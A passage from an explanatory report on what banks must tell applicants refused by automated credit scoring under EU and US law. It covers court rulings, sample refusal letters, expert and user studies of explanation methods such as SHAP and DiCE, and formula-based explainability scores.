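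When a lender cuts a cardholder's limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" is a true reason but too vague to be useful. The cardholder cannot tell whether the lender objected to gambling, pawnshops or a single large purchase. The CFPB cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had cut credit limits because customers shopped at places such as pawnshops and nightclubs. Few customers would guess that such purchases had affected their credit.

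In the occupation example, the model scores the applicant's job, and the lender cites "insufficient projected income". That reason may reflect the lender's sincere belief that certain jobs lead to lower earnings, but it would lead an applicant with a good salary to waste time sending in payslips. The CFPB notes that because lenders need not explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness, naming the factor precisely may matter even more.

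Disclosing a factor does not make it lawful to use. If a lender writes that it penalised someone for shopping in a particular district, the notice might comply with the rule on reasons and also be evidence of discrimination.

### Four tests for a refusal letter

Although the European and American rules differ, four tests recur in these decisions. The letter should be specific to the person, accurate about the factors the lender used, understandable, and detailed enough to help the person contest the lender's decision.

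| Test | Basis in EU decisions | Basis in US credit rules |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the person | The Berlin fine for general information; the Wiesbaden ruling | Specific reasons; "purchasing history" is too vague |
| True to the factors used | Procedure and principles "actually applied" | Factors "actually considered or scored" |
| Intelligible | A complex formula is not enough | Wording must not obscure the principal reasons |
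| Enough to contest | The person must be able to express a view and challenge the decision | The notice should help the applicant correct mistakes |

The fourth test is weaker in the US because the notice rule gives applicants no right to a human review. An American lender could therefore pass it by giving applicants less information than a European lender would need to give.

Consider how the tests apply to Joyce Patel, the fictional credit card applicant in PLEAD's slides. She scored 657 against a threshold of 739, after two missed payments and one late payment on the same card account. A bank might write to her:

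> We have refused your application for a credit card. Our automated system considers the details in your application, your payment history and data from credit reference agencies. Your result did not meet our lending criteria. Our scoring method is confidential, so we cannot give further details.

The letter is reasonably intelligible, since every sentence is easy to read and could be true. It is not specific, because the bank could send the same text to anyone it refused. It lists the data the system considers but not what led to the refusal, so Joyce cannot tell whether it is true to the factors that mattered in her case. She also has nothing to contest, because the letter omits the missed payments, the agency's name and the possibility of a review. In the final sentence, the bank uses the secrecy of the method as a reason to withhold facts about her own account.

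To write a better letter, the bank needs more than its own record. Suppose the agency confirms that the missed payments lowered her score the most, and that she would have scored 745 without them. The bank could then write:

> We have refused your application for a credit card. Our software made this decision automatically because your credit score was 657 and this card requires 739. [Agency] calculated the score. It was low mainly because your [lender] card account shows missed payments in November 2020 and January 2021. A late payment in March 2021 also lowered the score. We take these into account because people who have recently missed payments are more likely to miss others. Without the two missed payments, your score would have been 745 and we would have approved the card. If any of these records is wrong, or there is something else we should consider, you can reply to this letter,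 and a credit officer who can change the decision will review it. You can also ask us or [agency] for a copy of the data we hold about you.

Joyce can now check three payments against her bank statements. If the records are correct, she could still explain that she missed the payments while in hospital. The sentence about people who miss payments responds to the Wiesbaden court's demand to explain why the data are relevant, and an American lender could omit it.

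The new letter might still not satisfy the court in Wiesbaden, which wanted the factors ranked. The bank could link to a fuller list that includes factors such as income and length of employment. It also has to be sure that the sentence about 745 is true. If the card had a separate income requirement that Joyce did not meet, "we would have approved the card" would be false.

### Explanation or justification

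Górski rejects part of the tests' assumption that an applicant should learn what drove the decision, and wants banks to justify a refusal with facts, rules and an argument. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge may reach a view partly through intuition, but the parties want reasons they can assess against the law, and nobody expects the judgment to describe the judge's neurons firing. In Górski's view, describing a model's weights is much like describing those neurons.

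Górski notes that studies have found that people other than developers struggle with the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. In one study, lawyers found it hard to work with texts in which software had marked the passages that mattered most to its classification. A bank that passes such output on to customers may formally comply while telling them nothing they can use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". The studies of lawyers are only indirect evidence about loan applicants, but applicants would probably find the output at least as hard to use.

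Much of this agrees with the case law. The CJEU rejected bare formulas as explanations, and Górski mentions a claim that the Berlin authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions. But a reasonable justification may not give the real reason. In the CFPB's example, "insufficient projected income" is a sensible ground for refusing a loan, but the applicant would be arguing about income when the model had lowered their score because of their occupation.

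The comparison with judges also has a weakness. An appeal court can overturn a judgment if the judge's stated reasons are wrong, so those reasons help determine the result. But Alex could disprove every statement in a letter written after the scoring and still get the same score, unless those statements concerned data that the model used. A justification could also hide discrimination if the writer mentioned only the respectable factors.

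The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" makes it hard to defend a justification that departs from how the decision was made. A letter can still argue from facts and rules, provided that they affected the result. Górski could correctly reply that technical explanations are not fully reliable either, since different methods can give different reasons for the same output. This limits what a bank can promise about a complex model. If a bank cannot establish which facts and rules affected the result, it has a good reason to use a simpler model.

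### Why legislators leave the standard open

Legislators have some good reasons not to prescribe the content of an explanation. The GDPR covers credit scores, job applications and many other decisions, and a list written for one would not suit the rest. The CJEU noted that the word "logic" can cover many ways of using data. A detailed list could also go out of date as models change. The CJEU also held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance when trade secrets are involved, because authorities have to weigh them case by case.

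The American sample forms were meant to help lenders comply, but they create another risk. A lender with a checklist may tick the closest reason instead of working out the actual one. An open standard at least requires the lender to consider what the particular applicant needs to know.

The uncertainty burdens everyone who has to apply the standard before a court has interpreted it. The Wiesbaden applicant first asked SCHUFA for details in August 2018 and waited more than seven years for the ruling. In June 2020 the Hessian data protection commissioner had decided that SCHUFA's answer was sufficient, so a lender that followed its regulator's view at the time could later have found itself in breach. Similarly, in CK's case, one Austrian authority demanded more information and another accepted what she already had.

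Large banks can pay for legal advice and rewrite their letters after each judgment, but a small lender may find it cheaper to copy a competitor's vague wording and hope that nobody complains. Open-ended standards can also make lawyers unhelpfully cautious, because a customer could dispute each extra fact in a letter, while an omission may never be noticed.

Industry codes could reduce the uncertainty without new legislation. Article 40 of the GDPR allows trade associations to draw up codes of conduct, and the Datenschutzbehörde offered in its 2025 letter to discuss one for credit scoring. A code could include model letters and a list of the facts that lenders may withhold, which would give small lenders something better to copy. A court could still reject the code, as the Wiesbaden court rejected the Hessian commissioner's view.

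## Testing explanations with experts and recipients

A bank can test a refusal letter well before a court examines it. In the last phase of Huynh and colleagues' Explainability-by-Design, stakeholders judge whether each explanation suits its audience and achieves the goals in the specification. For a letter like Alex's, they need to check whether it contains the required content and whether the recipient understands it and can act on it.

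An explanation's content is the easiest part to check, because a compliance officer or a program can compare the letter with the specification. A US lender has to look for omissions as well as false reasons, because no factor that was a principal reason "may be excluded from disclosure" under the official commentary quoted by Shanklin and colleagues.

To check understanding, a tester could ask readers why the bank refused the loan, which records counted and how to request a review. Asking whether the letter is clear is less reliable, because readers may not notice what they have misunderstood. To check whether readers can act, the tester could give them the letter and bank statements showing that one of the reported late payments was made on time. The tester would then count how many readers find the error and write a challenge that a credit officer could use.

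A letter can pass one of these tests and fail another. An applicant refused because they haven't lived at their address long enough may understand the reason but be unable to act on it. Alex could successfully dispute a late payment without knowing how the agency calculates a score.

### Legal experts on four explanation methods

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations of a refused loan. They approached about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed an online questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

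In the questionnaire, the experts played a bank's internal legal consultant. The fictional bank used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The researchers built it from 1,000 German credit records from the 1970s, and about 82% of its predictions were correct. The bank refused a loan if the predicted risk was 0.5 or higher.

Every expert saw a global SHAP chart, which shows how much each factor contributes on average across all customers. Each also saw two of the following explanations of an individual refusal, selected at random:

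- **Local SHAP:** two charts of how the applicant's details moved the prediction, in one case from an average risk of 0.30 to 0.68.
- **DiCE:** a table with two altered versions of the applicant that the model would have approved.
- **LORE:** two if-then rules, one for the refusal and one for an approval.

Each explanation came with a short text, but the output was still far from a letter that a bank could send. In one of DiCE's alternatives, an applicant with no checking account would have got the loan with an overdrawn account and three or more dependants. LORE's rule for approval was "checking_account > 0.50", and a customer could not tell what balance 0.50 represented.

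The table summarises the experts' ratings.

| Method | Experts | Did it help them understand the decision? | Does it give enough of the reasons? | Could the applicant use it to contest the decision? | Could the applicant use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Not at all for some; others thought information might be missing | No | No | No |
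| Local SHAP | 8 | Yes for most, to varying degrees | No, by a small majority | Evenly split | Clearly not |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, but questions remained | No agreement | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Anything from "not at all" to "very well" | No | Half said no and half were undecided | No agreement |

DiCE was the only method that most experts considered good enough for contesting a decision, but most of those who saw it thought an average customer would not understand it. One expert valued it because customers could check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought customers would be pleased to learn from it how to improve their chances, but saw no way to use it to assess discrimination. An expert wrote of local SHAP that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

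Global SHAP did worst because it contained nothing about the applicant. One expert also suspected the chart was misleading, since it seemed to suggest that moving money from savings to a checking account would improve the chance of a loan. Experts found the local SHAP charts confusing too, and several wanted plain text instead. With LORE, they could not tell what would happen if something besides the factor in the rule changed in the applicant's life.

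The experts disagreed about how to improve the explanations. One wanted to give customers as much information as possible, while accepting that this could make an explanation harder to follow, and another preferred to use few methods. In the questionnaire, the experts favoured explanations of the individual case, but two interviewees also wanted a general explanation. Some interviewees preferred text and others preferred pictures, though most would have combined them.

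The experts also disagreed about what an explanation is for. In two interviews, experts argued strongly that the bank should justify its decision as well as describe how it was made, which is close to Górski's position. Another expert said that explanations are meant to show causes, not to establish lawfulness.

The questionnaire respondents thought none of the explanations threatened the bank's interests, such as its intellectual property, even though they were answering as the bank's own adviser. Some interviewees did see conflicts between the bank and its customers, and the risk that outsiders could reverse engineer the model also came up in the interviews.

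#### Correct and mistaken refusals

Each expert assessed two refusals, one where the model had correctly predicted a high risk and one where its prediction was wrong. Whether the prediction was correct hardly affected what the experts asked for. One expert wrote that it was "a matter of model, not the result".

This is a sensible position for someone writing a specification. When the bank writes to Alex, nobody knows whether Alex would have repaid the loan, so the bank cannot reserve its better explanations for mistaken refusals. But State and colleagues did not ask the experts to identify the mistaken refusal, so their result provides little evidence about whether any of the four methods would help an applicant notice an error.

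#### What the study supports

State and colleagues concluded that they could not call any of the methods compliant with the GDPR. The experts thought compliance depended on how far an explanation let people exercise their rights. The researchers recommend combining general and individual explanations, adding the reasons in plain language, and letting readers open further layers of detail. They also suggest translations and audio versions.

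The sample is too small to rank the methods. Only four people judged LORE, and a "small majority" of six could depend on one person's judgment. The rating charts count each expert twice, once for each refusal, so the sample looks larger than it is. Most of the experts came from the researchers' professional networks and were academics. State and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions were leading.

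The bank was also hypothetical, and the experts could assume its explanations were truthful. A real adviser would have to ask whether the chart matched the model. The experts considered only the GDPR and answered before the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, so they had no ruling on what the right to an explanation requires. They judged the output of four methods and never saw a letter like Alex's that names the payment records. The study is therefore good evidence that a bank should not send customers raw charts and rules, but it does not show how much better a letter would do.

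### PLEAD's interviews with staff

PLEAD did test written explanations. Huynh and colleagues held focus groups and individual interviews with eight people from the credit agency and four from a local authority's school admissions team. The interviewees were "overwhelmingly positive" about how useful the explanations were. The researchers placed validation outside the scope of their paper, so they report this in a footnote, without scores or the questions they asked.

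Staff are well placed to judge whether an explanation describes the process correctly, whether its wording would cause complaints and whether a colleague could use it on the telephone. They are also the intended recipients of some of PLEAD's explanations.

The credit agency's employees are poor substitutes for refused applicants. They know what a credit report contains and how to correct it, and they had no loan at stake. The agency had also helped create the credit card scenario, which may have made its employees more generous. Applicants might notice problems that employees would overlook, such as the sentence in Alex's letter that offers a review only if some of the data are incorrect.

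In PLEAD, Tsakalakis and colleagues want explanations to help people decide when to exercise their rights, which is a more demanding goal than pleasing staff. A project could test this by giving applicants a mix of sound and faulty decisions and checking whether they ask for a review of the faulty ones.

### Experiments on understanding

Developers often don't test their explanation methods with people. State and colleagues cite two surveys of the research, in which only about a fifth of the methods had been tested this way. Many of the existing tests measure what people think of an explanation. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), laypeople rated explanations in written scenarios. In one, a bank refuses a home renovation loan to Jane, a 67-year-old retiree, who wonders whether her age counted against her. Such ratings can help a bank choose its wording, but people could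 like an explanation that hides the real reason for a refusal.

Opinions and understanding need separate measures. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) describes an experiment that measured both, though for software that recommends things to groups of people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive no explanation, a text explanation or a graph. They asked participants whether they understood the system and set them three kinds of task with right and wrong answers. The table adapts the tasks to a loan.

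| Task in the experiment | Equivalent for a refused loan |
|---|---|
| Predict the system's recommendation in a new case | Would the bank approve someone with one late payment? |
| Choose a change that would alter the result | Which of these changes would have led to an approval? |
| Decide whether a recommendation is correct | Does this refusal follow from the bank's rules and the applicant's records? |

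The third task is closest to what an applicant needs for a complaint. A bank that only asked customers whether they understood its letter would miss those who wrongly believed they did.

Even simple questions can reveal problems with an explanation. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) reports a study in which 103 people from the UK, the US and Ireland each used one of two versions of a system that explained why a fictional customer, John, was refused a loan. One version gave the standard output of a contrastive method, and the other added the researchers' own extension. When the researchers asked what the system had decided for John, a common wrong answer was the name of the system. A bank should therefore check that readers understand the decision before testing them on the reasons.

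Another experiment suggests caution about contrastive explanations. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants assessed loan applications with help from an AI system and received explanations based on the importance of each factor, on rules or on counterfactuals. In the researchers' chart of the results, counterfactuals were associated with lower overall understanding of the information on the screen. Twelve participants described the rules as useful and easy to understand, while six said that counterfactuals were helpful and easy to read.

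These participants were in the position of a credit officer, so the result matters more for a bank's internal notes than for its letters to applicants. A counterfactual may be an indirect way to help someone assess a stranger's application, but a refused applicant can clearly use information about what would have led to an approval.

### Can recipients act on what they learn?

Applicants who are refused can accept that the decision was correct and change their circumstances, which researchers call recourse, or they can contest the decision by arguing that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that researchers have concentrated on recourse and neglected contesting.

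An explanation meant to help people get a different decision can fail to do so. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the example of a job applicant who learns that being three years younger would have led to an interview. A counterfactual may also ignore how one change affects another, such as the effect of a higher income on savings. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examines the common practice of ranking factors with SHAP or LIME and putting the top ones in a letter. It finds that this can harm borrowers by highlighting factors that they cannot change or whose change would not alter the result. Before recruiting readers to test a letter, a bank can check for this problem by changing each stated factor within realistic limits and running the model again.

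To contest a decision, applicants need evidence that it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish what the model decided from what it should have decided. In their notation, adapted here to a loan, the bank approves an applicant if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the recorded data, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability of repayment and τ is the bank's threshold. The bank's policy calls for approval if p(x) > τ, where x is the true data and p is the true probability. A refusal may be wrong because the data are wrong or because the model's estimate is inaccurate. It may also follow the policy correctly but turn down someone who would have repaid.

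They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to reverse its decision:

- **Incorrect data:** one of Alex's late payments belongs to someone else, and the corrected record would lead to an approval.
- **Conflicting models:** other models with equally good support would have approved Alex.
- **Neglected evidence:** a fact that the model never considered, such as a guarantor, would overturn the result.

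Standard explanation methods supply weaker grounds for contesting a decision. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. This shows that the model is wrong about some case similar to the applicant's, but the refusal itself could still be right.

This argument is convincing for explanations of a model's behaviour, but a letter listing the late payments and their dates does help Alex find incorrect data. Evidence about other models is much harder to obtain, because normally only the bank or an expert with access to its data could produce it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to these kinds of evidence.

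#### Explanations and access to evidence

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) compares the roles of explanations and evidence in 121 resolved disputes about automated decisions. The researchers rated the explanation in each case and recorded whether the people affected had access to evidence. The table shows how often those people held the organisation to account.

| Quality of the explanation | With access to evidence | Without access |
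|---|---|---|
| High | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

People with access to evidence succeeded in about 94% of cases and people without it in 8%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Among those with access, the quality of the explanation had almost no effect on success.

This does not show that explanations are useless. The disputes were not experiments, and people with strong cases may have found it easier to obtain evidence. About 84% of all the disputes succeeded, which suggests that the collection differs greatly from ordinary complaints about refused loans. Only four people had a good explanation but no evidence. Even if each had an even chance of winning, there would be a one-in-sixteen chance of all four losing. People who never learn why a bank refused them may not start a dispute at all, so explanations may also have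 an earlier effect that the table cannot capture.

The results do support specifications that require the letter to direct its recipient to the evidence, for example by telling Alex how to get a copy of each payment record.

A bank could test this with a fairly small experiment. One group would read the bank's current letter and another would read a new one with dated payment records. Both groups would also get the same bank statements, which contradict the letter on one point. About 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who find the error. Recent applicants would be better participants than online volunteers, and the bank should include some letters without errors to see whether the new version also encourages baseless complaints.

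### Measuring sufficiency by formula

Tests with people take time, so some researchers have tried to calculate how good an explanation is. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) proposes a "degree of explainability". It builds on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that explaining means answering questions to produce understanding, so a text explains more if it answers more questions about its subject.

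The evaluator first lists the aspects of the subject that need explaining, and the software combines each with general questions such as why, how, when and who. The software then splits the text into short statements and removes near-duplicates. A language model scores how closely each statement fits each question. The software adds up the scores for each question about each aspect, averages them over the aspects and then averages the results over the questions:

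average degree of explainability = (1 / number of questions) × Σ over questions [(1 / number of aspects) × Σ over aspects of the summed scores]

The next table applies the formula to a refusal letter, using invented scores, two aspects and two questions.

| Question | Late payments | Right to a review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| When? | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

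The letter's overall score is 0.425, the average of 0.60 and 0.25. The zero shows that the letter gives no deadline for requesting a review.

In Sovrano and Vitali's example about heart disease, a sentence about having an article accepted by a journal scores 0, while a sentence stating that angina happens when part of the heart lacks oxygen scores 0.29. The angina sentence scores highest on questions about causes and effects.

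The evaluation also covered a system that explains refused loans. Its output scored 0.46 with only the decision and some context, and 1.52 when it included the factors that would have changed the result. When the evaluator used a different language model, the scores were 0.23 and 0.86. Both models scored the fuller version higher, but the scores are hard to compare unless the evaluator always uses the same model.

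Sovrano and Vitali tested whether the scores reflect what people learn, using two earlier studies with more than 190 participants, who answered quizzes after using different explanations. They report statistically significant support for the measure. *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (2023) applies the measure to the documents in which online platforms explain their rankings.

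The formula cannot detect a false explanation, because it assumes that the text is correct. If Alex's letter gave the wrong month for a late payment, its score would barely change. The formula also gives every question equal weight. The loan system scored 1.53 for "why" and 1.46 for "where", although an applicant needs the reasons much more than any location. Since the scores for separate statements add up, a long manual could score higher than a clear one-page letter. The measure also has no pass mark, so a bank can use it to compare drafts or find gaps but not to establish that a letter is sufficient.

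#### A compliance score for explanation methods

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) present a more recent formula for rating explanation methods against the law. They decided which technical properties each relevant article of the AI Act calls for and how strongly, then rated ten methods on each property from 1 to 5. The table shows their ratings of SHAP and DiCE on the properties they consider relevant to Article 86.

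| Category | Property | Legal weight | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Includes only factors that influenced the result | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Faithfulness | Leaves out no factor that influenced the result | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness | Is hard to manipulate | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | Uses few factors | 1 | 3 | 4 |

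The formula takes the weighted average within each category, divides it by 5 and then averages the three results. SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, so its overall score is 0.80, the highest of any method for Article 86. DiCE scores 0.67.

State and colleagues' experts saw these methods differently. A small majority thought an applicant could use DiCE to contest a decision, but they were evenly split on local SHAP. Six and eight people are too few to refute the formula, and they were considering the GDPR, but the contrast suggests a gap in the formula, which has no term for whether a reader understands the explanation or can act on it. Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful".

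Sovrano and colleagues say their scores are meant to help people choose promising methods and do not prove compliance. ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. They found that moderate changes to the legal weights did not change the methods' ranking, but the ratings matter at least as much as the weights. For example, they note that faster, approximate versions of SHAP can be less faithful to the model. If such a version earned 3 instead of 5 on both faithfulness properties, its score would fall to 0.67, the same as DiCE's.
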